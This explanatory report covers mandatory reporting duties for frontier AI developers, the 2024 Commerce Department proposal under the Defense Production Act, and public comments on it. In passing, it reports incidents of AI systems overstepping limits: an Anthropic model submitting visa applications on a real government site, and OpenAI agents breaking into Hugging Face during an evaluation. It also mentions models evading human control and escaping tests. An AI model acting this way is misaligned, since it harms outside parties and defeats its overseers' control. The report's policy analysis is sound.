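# Mandatory Reporting by Frontier AI Developers: Industrial Policy and Safety Oversight

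## What are AI developers asked to report, and why?

Mandatory reporting rules require the companies that build the most capable AI models to disclose specified facts about their work. The facts may concern a model still in training, the computers used to train or run it, the tests it went through or an accident it caused. In the United States, such duties go back to October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The European Union and several US states have since written their own into law. Governments want the information partly to help an industry they count on for growth and defence and partly to oversee it, two aims that overlap less than one might expect.

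### Frontier models and training compute

"Frontier" refers to the most advanced AI capabilities at a given time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a model can leave the frontier just because better ones arrive. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model is one that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

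The definition includes the word "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. That word also makes the definition hard to use in a statute, as Anderljung and colleagues concede. A company with a half-built model cannot tell from that wording whether it has to file a report.

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mainly multiplications and additions, used to train a model. California's 2025 law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). A computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half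 days, to reach 10^26 at full speed. Real training runs well below peak speed, so it would take some weeks.

A training compute threshold has practical advantages. Developers know roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, because they have to budget for the chips. Small firms cannot afford to train models above the threshold, so they don't have to report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also considers training compute a useful proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for a limited use of the threshold, in which crossing it triggers further scrutiny, such as tests of what the model can do, and the results inform which safeguards the model needs. The paper also recommends that regulators adjust the threshold over time and combine it with other measures.

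That advice has aged well, because a fixed line covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, and misses strong ones as better algorithms achieve more with each operation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will have passed the EU's lower line of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that reliance on the 10^26 line alone had left the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, though it was a serious event. Anthropic has recommended a line of 10^25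 since June 2026 and expects the change to affect it more than most other developers, so its advice is hard to dismiss as lobbying for an advantage.

Training compute is still a reasonable way to decide which developers should have to report, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### Kinds of report

Developers file periodic reports on fixed dates and incident reports after particular events. The US Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024, for instance, would have required developers to report every quarter on training runs planned for the next six months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a good example of an incident report. Anthropic had a model practising on a copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete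 visa applications there between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Nobody was harmed over those visa forms, but drafters of incident rules have to decide whether to include near misses, which are events that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. They also have to decide how serious any other event must be before it counts. Their answers can differ widely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

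Reports also differ in who gets to read them. Answers to a Commerce Department survey are confidential by law. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish "frontier AI frameworks" that explain how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law also calls for published transparency reports (Inside Global Tech, *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation*, 2025). Developers publish some information voluntarily. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, a month after OpenAI had released its own. Labs rarely share such figures. Outside experts can find fault with a public report, but its author will leave out whatever a rival could use. A confidential report can include more, but its value depends on whether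 the officials who receive it can understand it.

Developers usually write these reports themselves, and readers take their word. Sometimes an outsider writes one instead. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, went into Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a frank notice about its limits. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers can therefore trust that someone independent looked, but they cannot retrace the reasoning. A developer can also publish its own figures first and let others check them later. Anthropic's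 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures on how much of its AI research AI performs and how it allocates computing power, along with a plan for embedded outsiders to monitor such figures.

### Two officials and one training run

Suppose a company notifies the government in April that it will start a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in a new data centre in July, and two officials read the notification.

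An official concerned with industrial policy wants to know whether a company has enough chips and electricity to finish its model, whether it depends on a single foreign supplier, whether public help would make a difference, and whether the armed forces could use the model if it turns out well. Reports on these matters help the government decide whether and how to support, steer or secure a domestic industry. When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in 2024, it wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the information would show whether it needed to act "to stimulate development" of such models. The press release from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as a way to assess "defense-relevant capabilities".

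Another purpose of reporting is safety oversight, which means judging whether models are safe, secure and reliable, and acting when they are not. Safety officials want to know whether the finished model could break into computer networks by itself or help a novice grow a pathogen. They also want to know who tried to make it misbehave, how long those testers had, whether they tested the version that customers will get, and whether the company can withdraw the model if it fails after release.

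A fair amount of the file is useful to both industrial and safety officials. Both need to know that the run exists, how big it is and when it starts. They also care who holds the model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the finished model, and how well the company guards them. Industrial officials worry that a theft would give a national asset to a foreign competitor, while safety officials worry that a dangerous tool could not be recovered once stolen. Both are also interested in the results of red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its flaws before others do, since the military can't use software that fails unpredictably.

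Some information is useful to industrial policy officials or safety officials, but not both. The Commerce Department's industry surveys usually cover employment, finances, supply chains and competitive outlook, and a safety official could skip nearly all of that. If a model tried to escape its test environment and failed, a safety official would want to know within days, with enough technical detail to understand the cause. An industrial policy official would have little use for that information unless the incident delayed the project.

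Industrial policy and safety officials need some of the same information but interpret it differently. If a company's computing cluster is twice the size the company reported in the spring, the industrial policy official can announce the growth as a success, while the safety official has reason to investigate further.

### What a reporting duty leaves open

A reporting requirement alone doesn't restrict what a developer can release. The company in the example could report that its model gives real help with weapons, release it the next morning, and still fully comply with the duty to report, though it might break some other law. A pure reporting regime penalizes developers for failing to report or for making false statements, not for how risky their models are.

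Unlike a reporting requirement, a licence requires the company to wait for permission. Anderljung and colleagues note that air travel, drug manufacturing and banking already use licences, and they distinguish a licence to release a model widely from a licence to develop it at all. In 2023 they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and weaker tools seem inadequate. They thought governments could consider reporting requirements immediately.

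Standards and testing are also distinct from reporting. A standard sets out how a developer should behave, either as a broad principle ("systems should be safe and secure") or as a precise rule that prescribes a particular test. Schuett and colleagues discuss this distinction at length. Testing produces evidence about a model, and reporting only passes it on. A law can require a company to report its test results without requiring it to run any tests, so a company that ran none would have little to report.

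A reporting duty is useful even without other requirements. Every stronger regulatory tool depends on it, since an authority cannot enforce a standard or judge a licence application without knowing what the company is doing. Reporting also gives companies a reason to take precautions, because they must describe them to someone else.

### Why governments begin here

Governments ask AI developers to report mainly because they don't yet know enough to choose the right rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, calls this problem an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Disclosure provides evidence without committing governments to much else. Under California's law, companies design their own precautions and publish the reasoning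 behind them, and public bodies have some power to check. The study calls this approach "trust but verify" and traces its first outline to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles to guide the drafting of the law.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest early statement of the idea. Three of its ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer. The paper points out that the best-known public database of AI incidents, which already held more than 2,000 reports, recorded only tangible harms from systems in use and so left out near misses and foreseeable dangers. It argues that better reporting would make everyone more aware of risks, push careless developers towards the habits of careful ones, and give policymakers enough information about the technology to regulate it sensibly.

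Their scheme sorts information by who should receive it. Facts about development, such as a model's architecture, its computing power and upcoming training runs, go only to the government. Facts about risks, incidents and safeguards also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit reports themselves. This condition stops a company from learning about its rivals' incidents without reporting its own.

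Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that companies would be reluctant to take part. A report can expose trade secrets, damage a company's reputation or supply evidence for a lawsuit, and no company wants to go first. They also noted that some developers may test less rigorously if the law compels them to disclose their test results. To address these problems, they proposed removing names from reports that go to competitors, punishing deliberate misreporting, and creating safe harbours, which are promises to reduce or remove the penalties for an event if a developer reports it. They left open when reports should be due. Developers could report a set number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of ability, though the second trigger is harder to define.

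The paper provides only thin evidence, since it argues by analogy from aviation, healthcare and finance and tests nothing. Its goals all concern safety rather than industrial growth. Yet the information it reserves for government, on hardware and planned training runs, is very close to what the industrial official in the example would ask for. A government that sets up reporting for one purpose will therefore already collect much of the information it needs for the other.

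By December 2026 frontier developers in the United States faced state, federal and European demands at the same time. The main steps were these:

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- January 2024: The Commerce Department sends developers a compulsory survey.
- May 2024: The EU passes its AI Act, which includes a duty to report serious incidents.
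- September 2024: The Commerce Department proposes quarterly reports.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts its frontier AI law, SB 53.
- Early October 2026: The White House launches a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.
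- 9 October 2026: The task force makes incident disclosure mandatory, a step that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) broke in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.
- Mid-October 2026: Three federal agencies publish voluntary practices for handling incidents.
- By November 2026: New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to California's.

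## How did the 2024 US proposal combine the two purposes?

The US steps of 2023 and 2024 were part of a single policy. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require AI developers to report to the federal government on an ongoing basis. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, took on this work. It began with a one-off survey and proposed a permanent reporting rule on 11 September 2024.

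The order's title referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but its reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct, fund and survey industry for national defence. BIS therefore had to explain why a survey of defence suppliers should cover, for example, tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It argued in the Federal Register that the country's defence needs AI that works safely. On that reasoning, BIS could collect information for both industrial policy and safety oversight under one law, but BIS said much less about what the government should do about a dangerous model.

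### From the order to the survey

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that learn from broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work in many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to perform well at such tasks, and it applied even if a model had safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. BIS's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception.

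Developers had to tell the government about:

- training and development, under way or planned, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team testing, and what they had done to improve those results;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and computing power.

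BIS began collecting this information on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It used its existing programme of industrial base surveys, which it normally runs at the request of the armed forces, NASA and other agencies to compare firms' performance and spot shrinking manufacturing capacity. According to the notice, some of those surveys include "a few non-standard questions", but such questions must have made up most of the AI survey.

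The notice doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, but a trade group's comments on the later rule give some idea of it. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) asked BIS to revise the benchmarks it collected as measures of general performance. It also asked for less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development, and for questions that reflected the role of external evaluators, who rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. These requests are specific enough to suggest that some of SIIA's members had filled in the survey. If so, BIS was already asking about safety governance in early 2024, in addition to chips and capacity.

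### The four arguments

BIS began its argument with military equipment. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to improve accuracy and handling, makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to respond to attacks faster. BIS expected foundation models to improve all these products. Since other countries were building the models into their own defences, American defence firms would have to do the same to keep up. BIS concluded that the government needed four kinds of information.

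One purpose of the proposal was industrial policy. The government did not know how many US companies were developing frontier AI models, planned to, or owned the hardware to do so, and it knew little about the models themselves. With this information, it could decide whether to stimulate development in general or support particular kinds of model.

BIS also argued that the government needed to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them, because an unpredictable model could cause accidents where the margin for error is small. The government would use the answers to judge how far defence firms could use each model, and whether it had to step in to make American products the safest and most reliable in the world.

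BIS made a similar argument about security. A hostile actor could disable or manipulate a model, so the government could not depend on one without knowing how well it would withstand attack. BIS wanted details of each company's cybersecurity measures, staff and practices to determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence.

Finally, BIS considered the risk that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to develop weapons, which the defence industry had to be ready for. BIS therefore wanted the results of any red-team tests that companies had run on four dangers: easier access to biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The government could then judge whether to invest in the defence industry, how to counter the dangerous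 abilities, and whether safeguards against theft and misuse were adequate.

### Safety as a quality of good equipment

The general public hardly appears in this reasoning. Safety matters in the notice because defence firms need products that work and because enemies may get hold of the same technology. BIS wanted many of the test results that a safety regulator would ask for, but it wanted them for defence reasons.

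A model that is very good at finding software flaws can be dangerous even when it is reliable, but a defence official would see it as an asset provided that it follows instructions and nobody steals it. BIS's reasons to worry about such a model were that it might malfunction inside a military product or that an adversary might use it. The notice covered much less about models that cause harm by themselves while still in their developer's hands. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no foreign power or weapon involved. BIS could have asked about an event like that under the "other information" heading, but it had not explained what it would do with the answer beyond working out what the event meant for defence.

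BIS mostly mentioned remedies available to a customer or sponsor, such as funding a type of model, encouraging more companies to build one, or steering defence firms towards sturdier products. A customer can decline to buy a product it finds unsafe, but that doesn't protect the product's other users. BIS came closest to a regulator's role when it wrote of ensuring that "adequate safeguards are in place", but the proposed rule contained no means of doing so.

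The defence rationale also gave companies grounds to resist questions. SIIA urged BIS to demand only records "narrowly tailored" to the national defence concerns in the notice. Groups that wanted more oversight had to argue in the same terms, so a request for raw test data, for instance, became a request for data pertinent to the national defence. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy quoted the policy's aim as securing safe and reliable AI for national defence and for the protection of critical infrastructure. It suggested that BIS restore critical infrastructure to the background section, which had left it out. The omission mattered because power grids and water systems are where a safety official would expect many of the worst civilian accidents.

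There is still a decent case for BIS's approach. In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the youth organisation Encode Justice argued that safety and reliability are "critical, not counter" to competitiveness, because the armed forces can't adopt AI with confidence until they know it is safe. This is right for failures that would concern a military user, but it applies less well to risks that such a user would accept or never encounter.

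### How the reports would have worked

The duty to notify BIS would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and machines connected by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second.

The proposal defined a computing cluster differently from the executive order. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, quotes the order as covering machines in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. BIS raised the threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre requirement. The change would have excluded some slower clusters, but could have included a fast one spread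 over several buildings.

The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and nonprofits were not exempt. The timetable was as follows:

- Every 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a covered company would email BIS a notice of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months.
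- BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them.
- If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, as many times as necessary.
- If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days, with the option of asking for more time.
- A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop writing.

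BIS would have learned little from a notice alone and much more from companies' answers to its questions. Those questions had to address the topics in the executive order but "may not be limited to" them, so BIS could change what it asked as the technology changed, without writing a new rule. Encode Justice saw this flexibility as a strength. The Center for AI Policy, which otherwise admired the design, wanted the final rule to describe the required information clearly, and companies wanted to know what they would have to answer.

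Companies that had completed the January survey would have had to report only additions and changes. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned its clients that a company that failed to give notice risked being forced to produce the information or being criminally prosecuted.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Zero was a serious possibility because BIS believed that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less compute than the order's threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person.

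### A cluster at the threshold

The two triggers fit together. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the speed at which the cluster really performs them:

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved)

At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of peak, the run would take 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days. The owner of a reportable cluster can therefore train a reportable model in about a month, which is a good reason to ask owners about their hardware even when they have announced no training plans.

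A training run could also start and finish between two quarterly notices. If a company filed its notice on 15 April and decided the next day to start an unplanned run that ended on 15 May, its next notice would not be due until 15 July. Even if BIS sent questions that same day, the answers would not be due until 14 August, three months after the model was finished and possibly long after its release. BIS had set itself no deadline for sending questions, so the delay could have been longer. The draft was also unclear about runs that fell between notices. Its introduction described reports on both the past quarter and future plans, but the paragraph on the contents of a notice specified only plans.

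Looking six months ahead works better for a project that a company has budgeted for, as most large runs were in 2024. Even then, an official who learns of a run in April can't yet know how the finished model will behave. The company reports red-team results in a later round of answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) basing the reporting frequency on the typical length of a large training run. That would mean monthly reports for a cluster at the reporting threshold.

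The timing would not work for biological models. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, and the same cluster at 40% of peak would reach it in about 42 minutes. BIS left those models to a separate survey. Encode Justice also pointed out that nobody had defined "primarily". A model whose training data are 60% biological would count. A model trained on twice as much data, 40% of it biological, might not, even though it would be trained on a third more biological data.

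Whether a company must report a training run also depends on how it counts operations. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A company that counted this as one would record a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations as 0.75 × 10^26, which is below the reporting threshold. SIIA asked BIS to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members had agreed on them after the January survey.

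### What the rule left out

The rule did not require developers to report incidents as they happened. If a model did something alarming on 16 July, its developer would not have had to tell BIS before October, and even then the notice would have covered training runs and clusters rather than the incident. BIS would have learned of the incident only if it asked a question whose answer included it.

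The proposed rule did not set a safety standard or require any tests. BIS could return an incomplete answer every two weeks until the company completed it, but the rule gave BIS no power to delay a training run or stop a release. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) told clients the same, and added that the information companies reported could lead to further regulation.

Because the answers would have been confidential, outside researchers could not have checked a company's tests, and customers could not have compared developers. The rule also had no channel for employees who thought their company's report was misleading.

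These gaps matter little for the industrial purpose, because officials can count developers without an incident trigger and make procurement decisions without the power to stop releases. They matter a great deal for safety oversight. The rule would have given safety officials a list of projects and a right to ask questions, which is more than they had before, but they would have had to rely on other laws or on persuasion to act on the answers.

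### What commenters told BIS

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 in docket BIS-2024-0047. It invited views on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the data.

The trade association SIIA accepted the basic idea of reporting and wanted it once or twice a year. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) took the same position and asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only. All three associations argued that the estimate of 333 hours per company was far too low. After surveying its members, the Chamber said that a report would involve the people who run the computers and build and test the models, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who advise them.

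The explanation is believable, though none of the three offered a figure. If BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would spend about 3,300 hours a year, which is less than two full-time jobs at a firm that can afford one of the largest computers in the world. The Center for AI Policy similarly called the cost minimal compared with that of training large models or running the clusters. The complaint is stronger if the hours come from a few safety researchers who would otherwise be testing models.

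The associations' practical concerns were stronger. They asked whether a company must describe the same cluster every quarter for as long as it runs, which the draft did not make clear. CCIA suggested that the company should only have to confirm that the cluster was still operating. SIIA warned that BIS might collect more information than it could usefully review. CCIA also thought that the quarterly schedule would burden BIS's staff, who would have to review a large volume of material quickly.

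Both sides criticized BIS's plan to have companies email their notices to an ordinary government address. SIIA observed that if a company encrypted an attachment and sent the password in a separate email, anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. The Center for AI Policy recommended an encrypted file-sharing platform. The weakness was awkward for BIS because one of its four arguments concerned how well companies protect their models, and a collection of reports on every frontier developer's defences would be valuable to a foreign spy. The associations also wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

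The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a different objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). It agreed that the data would help the government understand the country's industrial capabilities and weaknesses, but it considered training compute a poor measure of risk, so it found the reports better suited to industrial policy than to safety. It wanted thresholds based on performance, in line with draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, another Commerce Department body. It also worried about open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally and across borders, making it hard to say who "owns" the weights.

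Most safety-focused groups supported the rule and wanted it to go further. Their main concern was that quarterly reporting would be too slow. Encode Justice cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release, and that the team judged the model unsafe after a further review. Employees gave different accounts of the reason. On a quarterly schedule, BIS might not have heard of such a case for two and a half months. Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to ask questions outside the schedule, in the two weeks before a release and the two weeks before or after a large training run.

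Others proposed that companies report some findings without being asked. Chaudhry suggested that they report any unexpected dangerous ability within a week. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, suggested that they report major improvements with imminent implications for national defence within five days. MIRI also asked for ad hoc reports on significant surprises. All three proposals concern discoveries about what a model can do, so they would cover an accident or an escape only if it revealed a new ability. They are therefore similar to the incident reports of 2026, but not the same.

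The same groups doubted that BIS could trust what companies chose to report. Chaudhry recommended that companies submit the raw data from red-team tests, including odd results that testers usually discard, because an average can hide the single run in which a model gave real help with a weapon. He also wanted anonymised profiles of the testers, covering their expertise and financial ties to the developer. Finding no dangerous answers means little if nobody on the team knew enough biology to recognise one. Palisade proposed that BIS interview employees every quarter, choosing them itself from a staff list. Both commenters wanted a confidential channel through which workers could contradict their employer's report.

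Chaudhry's proposals on hardware would have served both purposes. He wanted a registry of large collections of advanced chips, reports from chipmakers on big sales, and identity checks on domestic customers who rent a lot of computing power. BIS could then have compared what a developer claimed with what its suppliers had sold it, and industrial policy officials would also have found the registry useful. But the proposals would have been far more intrusive than anything in the draft, and much of what he wanted would have required new obligations for companies that train no models.

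Palisade also suggested that companies forecast when they or others would reach particular dangerous abilities, and that they attach a short summary for readers without technical training. Both suggestions suited the defence rationale, and the forecasts would help defence planners at least as much as safety officials.

The trade associations and the safety groups disagreed less about timing than it seems, because they were mostly talking about different information. The number of chips in a data centre changes slowly enough for an annual report, but news that a model has learned to write working cyberattacks is too urgent to wait even a quarter. BIS had put both on the same schedule, which was too frequent for inventory updates and too slow for responding to an emergency.

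### How the proposal ended

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but BIS had also relied on the DPA and on a 2012 order that delegates DPA powers to the Commerce Department.

The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* explains that agencies use that stage for final rules or other final actions they expect within twelve months, and record withdrawn rules under "completed" actions. BIS had therefore not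 formally withdrawn the proposal when it compiled the agenda, months after the order behind it was revoked.

That listing is poor evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule. The same part of the agenda included an entry for rescinding the Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports, so BIS also used it for policies it intended to end. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025 lists a firearms licensing rule that appeared near the AI proposal on the agenda, but not the AI proposal itself. However, the report lists regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed, so a proposal that BIS quietly dropped might not appear there. No formal notice of withdrawal has come to light, and it is unclear whether BIS withdrew the rule after the 2025 agenda or let it lapse.

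## Can a defence production law authorise safety reporting?

President Trump revoked the order behind the 2024 proposal, but the Defense Production Act (DPA) remains in force, so another administration could use it to demand reports from AI developers again. Congress wrote the Act to keep the armed forces supplied, so a company could argue that questions about AI safety fall outside it. The choice of law also affects what officials can do with the reports, because they need statutory authority to act on what they learn.

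### What the Act lets a president do

The Act originally had seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including those that granted powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Title I lets the government require a company to accept a "rated" contract and fill it before its other business. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used these ratings to get face masks and ventilators on their own timetable. Title I also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that no government has used this power since the end of the Cold War.

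Title III provides subsidies, loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. The President must first personally determine that the product is essential to national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows how broadly a President can interpret that requirement. In October 2026 the Energy Department used the Act to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $50 million into power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia.

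Title VII contains most of the remaining powers. Section 708 lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with the President's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over actions taken under those agreements. The President must first find that conditions may threaten national defence. *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a memorandum of 11 June 2026 in which President Trump made such a finding. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said that month that the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". Title VII also includes section 705, which grants the information-collection power that BIS relied on in 2024.

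These powers are much better suited to supporting an industry than to restraining it. Suppose a report under section 705 shows that a new model gives real help with biological weapons. The government could pay for countermeasures under Title III. It could also approve a section 708 agreement under which developers warn each other about dangerous abilities and adopt common safeguards. Bullock and colleagues consider this a promising use of the Act because fear of antitrust law has discouraged such cooperation.

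None of the three titles includes an ordinary power to stop the model's release. Bullock and colleagues describe how a government might stretch Title I to get one. It could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its safety conditions, or order those that don't to do other work first. Bullock and colleagues consider this unlikely and call it unprecedentedly aggressive.

### The wording of section 705

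Section 705(a) lets the President demand information, reports and records from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. The President can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and can also inspect a company's books, premises and property. The power expressly extends to industry studies "assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

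The section also requires the President to issue regulations limiting the use of this power. Before an inquiry starts, someone with authority must define its scope and purpose, and officials must establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

Section 705(d) makes the answers confidential if the President considers them confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment, and any AI developer would ask. Officials may then publish or disclose the information only if the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

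The exception refers to national defence and does not mention public safety. If BIS learned from a confidential report that a widely used model gave dangerous instructions to hospital staff, it could not warn the hospitals on that ground alone. The President would first have to conclude that withholding the information harmed national defence. The President could reach that conclusion in a serious case, because the Act's definition of national defence covers the protection of critical infrastructure, but this is an awkward procedure for a routine safety warning. Confidentiality is much less of a problem for industrial policy, because officials can plan subsidies or purchases without publishing anything.

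### What an ordinary survey looks like

An industrial base survey usually starts when a military service or another agency is worried about a group of suppliers. BIS sends the companies a compulsory questionnaire about matters such as employment, finances, supply chains and research spending. It analyses the answers, writes an assessment and moves on to another industry.

In November 2026, for example, the Department of War and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defence industry. According to the notice, carried by Newsroom America, the survey focuses narrowly on the cost and time involved in getting printed parts qualified for use. BIS also assessed the suppliers of the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft in 2018 and the supply chains of the information and communications industry in 2022.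 The Commerce Department had already assessed the AI sector in 1994.

The 2024 AI proposal, by contrast, would have required quarterly reporting with no end date. BIS planned to use the answers to keep policymakers continuously informed, rather than to write a single assessment.

The safety questions departed less from past practice than the reporting schedule did. Bullock and colleagues point out that the C-17 assessment has more than ten pages on what manufacturers spent on physical and cyber security. That is a close precedent for asking AI developers how they guard their model weights, but a looser one for asking whether a model can copy itself or help someone make a weapon. Those questions concern the product's behaviour rather than the manufacturer's security. Still, a government that plans to build a component into military equipment has an obvious interest in how that component behaves.

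### Does AI safety count as national defence?

In 1950 the Act's definition of "national defense" covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980 and emergency preparedness in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it added "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure includes physical and computer systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes economic security and public health and safety.

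Even critics of this definition agree that it is broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition" to subsidise industries they favour. Farber (2026) expresses surprise at its breadth in the title of a post, *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* Decades of broad use make it hard to argue that the Act applies only to weapons factories, though a court might not approve every use.

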